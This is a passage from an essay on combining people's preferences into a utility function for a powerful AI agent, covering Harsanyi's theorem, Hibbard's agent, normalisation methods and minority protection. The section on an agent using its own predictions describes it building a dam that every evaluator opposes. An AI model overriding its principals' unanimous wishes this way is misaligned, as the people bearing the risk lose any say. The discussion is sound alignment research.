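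The Pareto premise looks the safest of the three. The forum post defends it by saying that it would be ridiculous for a group not to prefer A to B when every member does, and warns that any rule other than a weighted sum risks a choice that everybody opposes. Egalitarians have a reason to take that risk. In a case from Mongin and Pivato, rescaled here, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben does better. Under one policy the winner gets 0.81 and the loser 0.09, and under another they get 0.64 and 0.25. Ann and Ben each expect 0.45 from the first policy and 0.445 from the second, so both narrowly prefer the first. But the second leaves them less unequal however the coin lands. A society that adds the square roots of their utilities scores the first policy at 1.2 and the second at 1.3, so it chooses the second policy although both prefer the first. Hibbard's agent, which uses a concave transformation,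 might do the same.

One commenter replied to the post that a possible bad result is not decisive, because it also matters how likely and how bad the result is. Here each person loses 0.005, which many people would accept for a large reduction in inequality.

### Preference or well-being

Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark argued that even if all the premises hold, Harsanyi has not shown that society should add up people's welfare.

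The utilities in the theorem are numbers that represent a person's choices among lotteries. If Ann prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500, her utility must rise more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. This doesn't show that the second $500 would satisfy her more than the first, because she may simply enjoy gambling. If all her utilities are positive, cubing the number for every lottery changes the gaps between the numbers but not her ranking of the lotteries.

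In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each. In another, one person has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is the same, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first outcome and 3.2 in the second. A society that prefers the first can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, yet it gives priority to the worse off and does not maximise total well-being.

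Harsanyi saw little merit in this objection and called Sen's way of talking a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him on different grounds, arguing that the word "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi had no exact measure to get wrong. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with the sizes of boxes. A box that won't fit through a door is bigger than one that will, but "twice as big" could refer to height, the area of a face or volume. Similarly, we can measure differences in well-being by preferences among gambles, or by asking how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in a better state. The second method assumes that well-being adds up over time.

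The dispute matters less for designing an agent, because society's ranking is the same whether philosophers call it a sum of welfare or a sum of something else. Once everyone shares a scale, the theorem also implies that society should be as averse to inequality as people should be to risks to their own well-being. If people should be neutral about those risks, society should be neutral about inequality.

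Harsanyi and most of his commentators treat the individual rankings as people's preferences, while Greaves treats them as rankings of what is better for each person. Hibbard's ratings fit the first reading, since an evaluator may care about a forest that doesn't benefit her.

Harsanyi's theorem, however, requires utilities that match people's choices among gambles, and Hibbard's ratings may not. His agent could therefore take a gamble that every evaluator would refuse, which the Pareto premise forbids. The same mismatch arises in work on language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi to justify training a model on its users' average utility, but add that their utilities concern definite outcomes, whereas his theorem concerns gambles.

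### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same odds. In Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, each person has her own subjective probabilities, which can be inferred from her choices along with her utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that Harsanyi's approach fails when these probabilities differ from person to person.

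Suppose that Ann, Ben and society all satisfy Savage's conditions, that society follows the Pareto principle, and that Ann and Ben rank at least one pair of options the same way. Mongin showed that Ann and Ben then cannot differ in both their values (utility functions) and their beliefs (probabilities). This is because a weighted sum has to multiply Ann's utility if it rains by her probability of rain, and Ben's by his, and no single social probability can replace both for every choice. If they had the same values, society could use a weighted average of their probabilities.

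*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with a bet. A robot is about to divide a cake between two people, whom we again call Ann and Ben. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Ben is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

A robot that adds their utilities with equal weights will split the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. But both would rather bet, with Ann taking the whole cake if it is red and Ben taking it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from the split. Changing the weights does not help. If Ann's share of the weight is below a third, the robot always gives Ben everything, and if it is above two thirds, it always gives Ann everything. Between those values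 it always splits the cake. At exactly a third or two thirds, two options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

### Weights that follow predictions

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, when each judges by her own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a policy must look like when two people disagree about the facts. At each step, the agent has to maximise

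w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂.

Here w₁ is the first person's starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability of everything the agent has observed so far under her original beliefs, and E₁ is the action's expected utility for her under her own beliefs. The other three terms are the same quantities for the second person.

In the cake example, suppose Ann and Ben each start with a weight of 0.5. If the robot sees a red cake, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Ann now counts nine times as much as Ben, so she gets the whole cake. After a second, independent observation to which Ann again gave probability 0.9 and Ben 0.1, she would count 81 times as much. When people share the same beliefs, they give each observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes and Harsanyi's formula holds as a special case.

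In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses Harsanyi's theorem to discuss how a machine should act for many people. He notes that the result depends on people sharing the same beliefs, and that if they don't, the weights must shift toward those whose beliefs turn out to be more accurate.

Both people would agree to this arrangement in advance, because each expects to win. It suits Critch's case, in which two countries might share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. It is much less attractive as a way to treat everyone on Earth. Ben goes without cake because he was wrong about its colour, and over many years the agent would come to ignore people who started with mistaken beliefs, however much they needed its help.

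Critch also lists gaps in his result. The result assumes that people know one another's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. People may gain by misreporting their beliefs. The result also does not show what the starting weights should be, because a policy that serves one person and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal too.

It is unclear whether an agent should respect Ann and Ben's unanimous wish to bet, because they want the bet for incompatible reasons. Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity". People may be entitled to their own values, but evidence can show that their probabilities are wrong.

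Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only where people's probabilities agree. Mongin and Pivato show that even this can go wrong. Suppose exactly one of three possibilities is true, and Ann and Ben both start by giving the first and third a probability of 49 per cent each and the second 2 per cent. Ann then learns that the third is false, and Ben learns that the first is false. Each now gives the second a probability of about 4 per cent, so both prefer an option that pays out unless the second is true. But their combined evidence shows that the second is true. An agent that combines people's evidence can therefore do better than one that defers to their shared conclusion.

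### An agent that uses its own predictions

Hibbard's agent takes this approach. It relies on its own forecasts, so there is only one set of beliefs. Mongin's clash therefore does not arise, and the weights stay equal. The agent would split the cake whatever colour Ann and Ben expected it to be.

An agent that combines the evaluators' utilities with its own beliefs can overrule their unanimous preference about what to do. Suppose every evaluator rates the future with a new dam at 0.8 if the dam holds and 0.1 if it bursts, and the future without it at 0.6. They all think the dam has a 60 per cent chance of bursting, so they value it at 0.38 and oppose it. The agent puts the risk at 5 per cent, values the dam at 0.765 and builds it. If the agent is wrong about the risk, the evaluators bear the consequences, even though they had no way to make their doubts count in its decision.

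In the forum discussion, the post's author defends this kind of deference. He or she argues that a very capable AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone, so the Pareto principle should refer to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. Another commenter was unsure, because the answer may depend on whether people share the same priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. That doubt applies to Hibbard's agent, whose prior gives higher probability to shorter programs. This is a reasonable rule for prediction, but people with other priors could see all the same evidence and still disagree with the agent. Evidence may never settle some disagreements, such as those about what happens after death.

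The agent's beliefs and the evaluators' values are also harder to separate than they seem. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that what counts as an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, a model human might visit a future in which a nuclear reactor stands beside her town. She may give that future a low rating because she expects an accident, while a neighbour with the same values trusts the reactor and gives it a high one. The agent would average their ratings as if the two people had different values. It would also count the risk of an accident twice, because it already allows for that risk when it rates later moments.

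## A common scale for different people

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the scale of each person's ratings, and the choice of scale can change the result. In the example of futures P and Q, the agent chose P because its ratings averaged 0.60 and Q's averaged 0.55. Suppose we double all of Cara's numbers, so that she gives P 0.2 and Q 1.1. The new numbers describe her preferences as well as the old ones did, but P now averages about 0.63 and Q about 0.73, so the agent chooses Q. Multiplying her original numbers by anything above 4/3 has the same effect.

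We can make either of two options win by multiplying each person's utilities by a suitable positive number, as long as somebody prefers that option. The same is true with three or more options, except that an option cannot win if everybody prefers some lottery among the other options to it. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.4. A coin toss between the two favourites is worth 0.5 to each of them, so no multipliers can make the compromise win.

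Harsanyi's basic theorem, which allows weights of any sign, may place no restriction on the social utility function. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out that if there are at least as many people as outcomes, some set of weights will usually reproduce any given social utility function. An agent that serves billions of people needs a further principle for choosing the weights and the scales they apply to.

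### Robbins's objection

Robbins (1932), in an influential essay on the method of economics, argued that comparing one person's utility with another's is not scientifically legitimate. Cara's choices can show how strong her preference for Q is relative to her other preferences, but not how it compares with Ann's preference for P. On this view, anyone who thinks that Cara would lose more than Ann would gain is making a value judgement.

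In a 1938 comment reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), Robbins called the practical implications of his disagreement with fellow economist Roy Harrod "very slender". *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) describes two groups of economists who went on comparing different people's utility. One group agreed that such comparisons are value judgements but was willing to base policy on them. The other thought that they belong in scientific economics.

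The first group's position is enough for the designer of an AI agent, who has to make value judgements anyway. A designer who refuses to compare people is left with only the Pareto principle, under which the agent may prefer P to Q only if nobody prefers Q. With billions of evaluators, somebody would prefer Q in almost every case.

Everyday experience supports the second group. Most of us would say without hesitation that a woman whose house is on fire has more at stake than a neighbour who dislikes the smoke. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, also think that we can very often compare the strength of different people's preferences. But we are much less sure about closer cases, such as Cara's loss against Ann's and Ben's gains, and those are where the scale matters most.

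Another reply, in *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999), tries to derive the comparison from preferences alone. It starts from the idea that we can judge whether Ann prefers P to Q more strongly than Ben does only by looking at how each ranks P and Q against other options. For example, Ann might accept a 30 per cent risk of her worst future to get P instead of Q, while Ben would accept only a 1 per cent risk of his. That is evidence about strength, but it measures Ann's preference against her own worst future and Ben's against his, so we still have to assume something about how their worst futures compare.

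### Capping ratings and stretching them

Hibbard limits each person's ratings to between 0 and 1. He calls this an "implicit normalization" and thinks it is a fair way to settle disagreements. His comparison with "one person, one vote" is only partly right, because every ballot in an election has the same effect on the count, while the limit only gives everyone the same maximum effect. People who use less of the scale have less influence.

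Suppose an evaluator called Dev never gives a rating below 0.4 or above 0.6. In a group of three, he can move the average by at most 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07, while someone who uses the whole scale can move it by 0.33. It would take five people like Dev to balance her. (She could also gain influence by exaggerating.)

Range normalisation would remove this difference. It rescales each person's ratings with the formula

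(rating − her lowest rating) ÷ (her highest rating − her lowest rating),

so Dev's 0.4 becomes 0, his 0.5 stays at 0.5 and his 0.6 becomes 1. Hibbard's equations contain no such step and use the ratings as given.

Which treatment is better depends on why Dev's ratings are so close together. If he doesn't care much what happens, the cap rightly gives him little influence, and stretching his ratings would inflate mild preferences into strong ones. If he cares as much as anybody but is cautious with numbers, the cap gives him too little influence, and stretching corrects that. He might also be saving 0 and 1 for something like hell and heaven. Then stretching his ratings over all conceivable futures would change nothing, because he already uses the whole scale, but stretching them over the futures the agent can bring about would give him full influence. The agent can't tell from his ratings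 alone which case applies.

The same question arises for people who feel much more than others. Suppose Cara has a condition that makes bad futures far more painful for her than anything Ann can experience, and good futures far more pleasant. Under the cap, the result depends on what evaluators take the ends of the scale to mean. If 0 means the worst that any human could feel, Ann will keep to the middle of the scale and Cara will use all of it, so Cara counts for more, though never for more than one full unit. If 0 means "the worst for me", both will use the whole scale, and Cara's agony will count no more than Ann's milder suffering. Hibbard does not say which he intends. Range normalisation always gives the second result, because it removes differences in people's capacity to feel.

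Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three things someone might mean by putting people on a common scale. The first is a factual claim that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart. The second is a claim about fairness, that although some people have wider ranges, we should not let a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong preferences, dominate every decision. The third is that there is no fact about how people compare, so the scale is only a convention for reaching an equitable agreement.

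The factual claim looks false in Cara's case. Hibbard's talk of fairness fits the second reading better, and limiting the influence of someone with a huge capacity for pleasure seems fair. But a rule that does this will also treat one person's agony as equal to another's disappointment, which is much harder to justify.

### How the options change the scale

Range normalisation also needs a list of options, since a person's best and worst depend on what is on it. If the list contains only P and Q, then for anyone with a preference, the preferred option is scaled to 1 and the other to 0, which discards whatever their ratings conveyed about how strongly they preferred it. Ann and Ben both end up with P at 1 and Q at 0, and Cara with the reverse. P wins with an average of 0.667 to Q's 0.333, which reflects only the two-to-one majority for P.

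Ann and Ben rate a third future, S, at 0, and Cara rates it at 0.56. Each cell below gives the original rating and then the rescaled one.

| Evaluator | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 → 1 | 0.55 → 0.611 | 0 → 0 |
| Ben | 0.8 → 1 | 0.55 → 0.688 | 0 → 0 |
| Cara | 0.1 → 0 | 0.55 → 0.978 | 0.56 → 1 |
| Mean after rescaling | 0.667 | 0.759 | 0.333 |

S comes last, but Q now beats P, although nobody has changed their mind about P or Q. Ann and Ben find P and Q fairly similar compared with S, so on the new scale their preference for P over Q shrinks to 0.39 for Ann and 0.31 for Ben. Cara thinks S is about as good as Q, so her preference for Q over P stays close to 1.

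An added option can change the winner even if nobody supports it. Suppose that instead of S we add a future rated 0 by Ann, 0 by Ben and 0.05 by Cara, which all three rank last. Q then averages about 0.77 and P 0.70. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with observing in 1951 that 0-to-1 scaling is sensitive to adding or deleting options that are worse for everybody than some other option. Anyone who can add such options to the list may therefore be able to change the winner. Hibbard's capped ratings avoid this problem if evaluators don't adjust their ratings when they see new options. P then stays at 0.60 and Q at 0.55 whatever else is on the list.

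One remedy is to set the range using every conceivable outcome, not only the options on the current list. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives an example with five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. With only x and y on the list, range normalisation gives x a score of 4 and y a score of 1. But suppose the list also includes, for each of the four, an outcome in which that child dies. Losing one toy out of 1,001 then barely lowers a child's score, so y scores nearly 5 and x scores 4.

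The wider list also keeps the agent's choices consistent. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that any method that rescales separately for each decision can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. For range normalisation, this follows from the majority result. If Ann ranks three futures A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people support each of those recommendations. Separate rescaling also treats every decision as equally important to everyone, even if Ann could die and Ben would only be inconvenienced.

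But the wider list makes ordinary decisions depend on people's feelings about extraordinary futures. Suppose Ann and Ben feel the same about every future that is likely to happen, but differ about a thousand years of torture, which a very powerful AI might be able to inflict. Ann is horrified by the thought, while Ben thinks it would be no worse than a painful death. Ann gives the torture 0 and all ordinary futures between 0.98 and 1, but Ben spreads the same ordinary futures over the whole scale. Ben then has fifty times as much influence as Ann on every realistic question.

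Peitler and Schlag prove that if the agent works from preferences alone, and society's ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, strict Pareto and equal treatment of persons, then the ranking must depend on at least one of two things: which options are on the menu, or what people think of options that are not on it. If the designers allow only the first dependence, then under Peitler and Schlag's other conditions they have to rescale each person's evaluations over the menu. If they allow only the second, they have to rescale over all possible options.

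This result does not apply to Hibbard's cap because ratings contain more information than preferences do. Someone with the same preferences as Dev might use the whole scale, and the agent would give that person five times Dev's influence. The cap therefore works as a common scale only if people mean the same thing by the same number, and Robbins thought nobody could make that kind of comparison between people scientifically.

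Peitler and Schlag also compare range normalisation with consumer surplus, which measures in money how much buyers gain from a purchase. In their example, a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price reduces the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so total surplus is higher. Peitler and Schlag instead set each group's surplus at 1 when the price equals the cost of production, here zero. On that scale, the single price reduces the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices give a higher average score. Adults have more surplus to gain mainly because they will pay more, and measuring surplus in money counts this as if they cared more.

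### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the sum of range-normalised utilities relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens derived it by weakening the conditions of Arrow's theorem. Arrow had shown that no rule can turn individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, avoiding a dictator, and satisfying *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This last condition requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

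Brandl gives a reason to relax Arrow's condition. Suppose Ann rates three options at 1, 0 and α, and Ben rates them at 0, 1 and α. Their rankings are the same for any α between 0 and 1, so the condition requires society's ranking to stay the same too. But if α is 0.9, the third option is nearly ideal for both of them and seems clearly the best, and if α is 0.1, the third option seems clearly the worst. Relative utilitarianism gives the same results, since the third option scores 1.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, while each of the others scores 1.

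Dhillon and Mertens assume that individuals and society all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They then add, roughly, the following:

- *Individualism*: if nobody has any preferences, neither does society.
- *Non-triviality*: society is not always indifferent between everything.
- *No ill will*: society does not systematically go against a person's preferences when nobody else has any.
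- *Monotonicity*: suppose society is indifferent between two options, and someone who had no preferences comes to favour one of them. Society does not then favour the other.
- *Anonymity*: if two people swap preferences, society's ranking stays the same.
- *Continuity*: small changes in people's preferences don't cause large jumps in society's.
- *Independence of redundant alternatives*: an option is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for every person. Society's ranking of the other options must not depend on people's preferences about redundant ones.

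Only relative utilitarianism satisfies all the listed conditions, except in special cases where people's preferences are all identical or directly opposed. The last condition is the weakened version of Arrow's. It still allows the ranking of P and Q to depend on S, because no lottery between P and Q is exactly as good as S for all three evaluators. Ann and Ben think S is worse than any such lottery, and Cara thinks it is better.

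Peitler and Schlag's proof, which uses somewhat different conditions, makes it easier to see why the weights are equal. Suppose we add, for each person, an option that is best for her and worst for everybody else. These options differ only in whom they favour, so a society that treats people alike must be indifferent between them. On the 0-to-1 scale, the value of each option is the weight of the person it favours, so the weights must be equal. Peitler and Schlag's conditions ensure that adding or removing these options does not change the weights.

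Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, show what a designer gives up by accepting conditions like these. They imagine a social planner who moves a little probability from Ben's worst outcome to his best, and ask how much must move from Ann's best to her worst to leave the planner indifferent. They then require this exchange rate to depend only on Ann's and Ben's preferences, which rules out protecting minorities by giving people extra weight for having unusual preferences. They also require the rate to stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, so the planner cannot give people less weight for having bad taste. Together with anonymity, these requirements fix the rate at one for one.

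Börgers and Choo mean this to describe how planners might choose, and say they do not ask how anyone *should* compare people. Their theorem, like Dhillon and Mertens's, shows which commitments lead to 0-to-1 scaling, but it gives no independent evidence that Ann's distance from worst to best matters as much as Ben's. Economists still disagree about that assumption. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that 0-to-1 scaling has appeared in the literature many times and that critics have attacked it almost as often.

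### Variance normalisation

Range normalisation uses only a person's highest and lowest ratings and ignores how the others are spread between them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that this gives too much influence to anyone who sorts options into two groups. They mostly discuss how someone unsure about ethics might weigh moral theories, which is much like an agent weighing people's evaluations.

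In one example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can be, with ten billion lives of agony as the worst possible outcome. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to the view that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so even at 1 per cent the absolutist view outweighs the utilitarian reason to lie, and she must tell the truth.

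They propose to equalise variance instead, which is the average squared distance of a person's ratings from their mean. In practice this means dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose there are ten futures. Ann rates five of them at 1 and five at 0. Ben rates one at 1, one at 0 and the other eight at 0.5. They both use the whole scale already, so range normalisation changes nothing. Consider these two futures:

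| | Future X | Future Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's rating | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's rating | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total after range normalisation | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total after variance normalisation | 4.24 | 4.47 |

All of Ann's ratings are 0.5 away from the mean, so her standard deviation is 0.5. Ben's is √((0.5² + 0.5²) ÷ 10), or about 0.224. After dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation, X scores 1 ÷ 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 0.224 = 4.24, and Y scores 0 + 1 ÷ 0.224 = 4.47. Variance normalisation picks Y because Ben rarely feels strongly, and this is one of the few choices where he does.

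Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend the method with a principle of "equal say", which they make precise in two ways. In the first, they treat each person's ratings as the coordinates of a point, with one axis for each option. They measure the person's say by the point's distance from the diagonal line where all ratings are equal, because someone who rates every option the same has no effect on the decision. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. If distance instead means the largest gap along any one axis, the same argument supports range normalisation, and they concede that the ordinary measure is not obviously the right one.

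The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we give one person slightly more weight without knowing how the total weight will be divided between people. Her expected gain, measured on the common scale, should be the same whoever she is. There is a proof that only variance normalisation achieves this. If we equalise only the chance that the extra weight changes the decision, and ignore how much the change matters to her, the argument instead favours making the average gap between two options the same for everyone.

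Fairness may apply only to people, in which case giving one theory less say than another would not be unfair. That would not weaken the case for giving Hibbard's evaluators equal say, because they are people. It is still unclear, however, which measure of "say" is fair.

Variance normalisation is also sensitive to the list of options. With only two options, they are exactly two standard deviations apart for everyone who is not indifferent, so the result is again a majority vote. Adding near-copies of an option leaves everyone's range unchanged but can change the variances, and therefore the result. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would therefore weight options by how likely the decision-maker is to face them. They base these probabilities on its beliefs before it has seen any evidence, so that the scale does not shift as it learns. Hibbard's agent, which regularly relearns its model of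 the world, would have to keep these original probabilities for this purpose. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator writes that the project failed in a certain sense because no method clearly stood out.

Giving everyone's utilities equal variance, like giving them equal range, doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose Cara would be in agony in one of a hundred possible futures and equally content in the rest. The gap between agony and contentment is then about ten of her standard deviations. If she would be in agony in half of the futures, the gap falls to two standard deviations. Ann's gap between mild disappointment and contentment is also two standard deviations if she would be mildly disappointed in half of the futures and equally content in the rest.

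## Equal weights, majorities and minorities

Putting everyone's ratings on a common scale doesn't settle how much each person's ratings should count. Hibbard's equation 7.8 divides the sum by the number of evaluators, so each of eight billion people has a weight of one eight-billionth. His book also contains a more general formula, equation 10.2:

u = Σ c(d) × u_d

Here u_d is evaluator d's rating of a future, c(d) is her weight, and all the weights add up to 1.

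### Reasons for equal and unequal weights

The main reason for equal weights is impartiality. If Ann's weight is twice Ben's, the agent will give Ann a benefit worth 0.3 to her over giving Ben one worth 0.5 to him, only because of who she is. Anyone who wants unequal weights has to name a difference between people that justifies them, and people disagree deeply about which differences would. Hibbard adds a political reason. He expects people's selfish wishes to balance out under equal weights, and thinks this serves social stability. But stability also depends on who is able to cause trouble, and a company that could build the agent for itself may not accept a weight of one eight-billionth for each of its employees.

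In his interview with Muehlhauser, Hibbard says that AI developers deserve a reward for their success, and suggests giving them larger weights. He also thinks people have a right not to lose control of their lives to a powerful AI and its wealthy owners, and he leaves open how to reward developers while protecting that right. Extra weight is a strange reward because it gives developers more say over everyone else's future. If 1,000 developers each counted a million times as much as an ordinary person, they would hold about a ninth of the total weight in a world of eight billion people.

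A better argument for unequal weights is that some people have more at stake. Ratings already partly reflect this, since people unaffected by a dam will usually rate the valley about the same with or without it. Giving the villagers extra weight would then count their stake twice. The argument is stronger when many people have mild opinions about other people's lives. Suppose 1,000 outsiders dislike a village's customs and rate the future 0.02 higher if the village gives them up, while the 20 villagers rate that future 0.9 lower. With equal weights, the outsiders' total gain of 20 exceeds the villagers' total loss of 18. Smaller weights for outsiders would reverse the result, but somebody would have to decide whom a custom affects, and Hibbard chose ratings partly to avoid relying on such judgments.

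Competence is another possible ground for unequal weights. Suppose Ann and Ben both judge how good a future is for a certain child. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben. The most accurate weighted average weights each person in proportion to one divided by the variance of their errors, which gives Ann 0.9 and Ben 0.1. The error of that average has a standard deviation of about 0.095, compared with 0.158 under equal weights. But this reasoning applies only if Ann and Ben are estimating the same thing. If each is rating the future from their own point of view, Ben's less consistent judgment is no reason to count his interests a ninth as much as Ann's.

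Designers may also need unequal weights to correct an unrepresentative sample. If half of a population is over fifty but only 20 of the 100 evaluators are, counting each older evaluator four times as much as each younger one gives the two age groups equal total weight. Hibbard's agent would not need this correction, because it models everyone.

### Weight and influence

Two people with equal weights can have very different effects on a decision, because each person's influence depends on the gaps between their ratings of different futures. As Hibbard notes, an evaluator who gives every future the same rating, whether high or low, has no effect.

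Influence also depends on who agrees with whom. Cara has the largest gap of the three between P and Q, but she still loses because Ann and Ben both prefer the other option. If Ann and Ben agree on most questions, she will lose most of the time.

The forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes an extreme case in which 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. An AI that followed the Condorcet criterion, always choosing the option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote, would hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares would drop the idea, because persecuting nearly half the country could start a civil war. A very powerful AI could carry out the persecution without that risk.

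An average of ratings protects the minority in this case. If the 51 per cent each gain 0.02 and the 49 per cent each lose 0.6, the average falls by about 0.28, so the agent rejects the change. Smaller minorities are less safe. Suppose everyone rates life at 0.6, and a new arrangement would raise the majority's ratings to 0.65 and lower the minority's to 0.2. The agent will adopt it if the minority is less than a ninth of the population.

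Hibbard discusses this danger as the "tyranny of the majority". He argues that the general population is probably more trustworthy than ambiguous rules that a few people interpret. He also concedes that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery survived for most of a century under the US Constitution.

Other ways of combining ratings can give one person too much influence. The forum post considers an AI that equalises the variance of everyone's ratings before adding them, and gives the example of Bob, who gives one option the highest rating and all the others the lowest. If there are N options, Bob's favourite is about √N of his standard deviations above the rest. For someone who rates half the options at 1 and half at 0, the gap is only two standard deviations. With enough options, Bob can therefore outvote everyone else on Earth. To outvote eight billion opponents who rate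 half the options at 1 and half at 0, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, which is not many for an AI that can rearrange the world in countless ways. Under Hibbard's 0-to-1 limit, Bob can't contribute more than one point to the sum.

### What averaging filters out

Hibbard also expects averaging over many people to filter out the inconsistencies in their ratings. How well this works depends on whether people make the same mistakes.

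Suppose each evaluator has a considered rating that she would give after full reflection, and her actual rating differs from it by an error with variance σ². If the errors of n evaluators are independent and zero on average, the error in the mean has variance

σ² ÷ n.

With σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.2 for one evaluator to 0.02 for a hundred and 0.002 for ten thousand.

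Now suppose that the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n).

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term in the brackets. If ρ is 0.1 and σ is still 0.2, a hundred evaluators have an error of about 0.066, and adding more can't bring it below about 0.063, which is the error of ten independent evaluators.

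Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. If every evaluator rates a certain kind of future 0.15 too high, the mean will also be 0.15 too high, and the ratings may agree so closely that nobody suspects a problem.

Hibbard's design has its own sources of shared error. A single learned program simulates all the evaluators, so if it misjudges how people would react to an unfamiliar way of life, it may misjudge everyone in the same direction. The simulated evaluators also all judge the future from the same short visit, so they could all miss the same slow harm. Prejudice is another source. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard proposes filtering hostile wishes out of the utility function, which would be unnecessary if averaging removed them.

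Even independent errors can lead the agent to make the wrong local decision. Suppose a choice matters only to 200 villagers, who each rate one option 0.9 higher than the other, for a total of 180 points. A billion other people are indifferent, but the agent estimates the difference between each person's two ratings with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.01. The total error then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000,000,000, or about 316 points, so the agent would choose against the villagers more than a quarter of the time. It could reduce this problem by using the same random draws to simulate both options.

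### How a minority fares when preferences are averaged

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose between two possible outcomes of an unavoidable car accident. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to combine the answers. Each participant gets a preference vector, a list of numbers showing how much each feature of an accident matters to them. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching number. The car uses the average of everyone's vectors.

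Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how this affects minorities. Their results matter for averaged ratings too, because averaging the vectors gives each outcome the average of its scores. They also give all the vectors the same length, so everyone's scores for the randomly drawn outcomes in their model have the same variance.

In the model, a population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same vector. The larger the angle between the two groups' vectors, the more pairs of outcomes they disagree about. They disagree about half of all pairs at 90 degrees and all of them at 180 degrees. The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors, and if it is a third of the way from the majority's to the minority's, the minority gets its way in a third of the disputes.

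For a minority of 30 per cent that reports its preferences honestly, the model gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and the share it wins is smallest when it disagrees most strongly with the majority. This happens because the opposing parts of the two vectors cancel out, and what remains of them points in the majority's direction.

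Feffer and colleagues treat it as fair for each group to win disputes in proportion to its size, but a defender of averaging can question that benchmark. Under averaging, a 30 per cent minority wins a dispute when the gap between its scores for the two options is more than 7/3 of the majority's gap. If the gaps measure what people have at stake, the minority wins the cases that matter most to it. This defence fails when the groups are almost exactly opposed, because both gaps are then about the same size in nearly every dispute, and the minority hardly ever wins, however much it cares.

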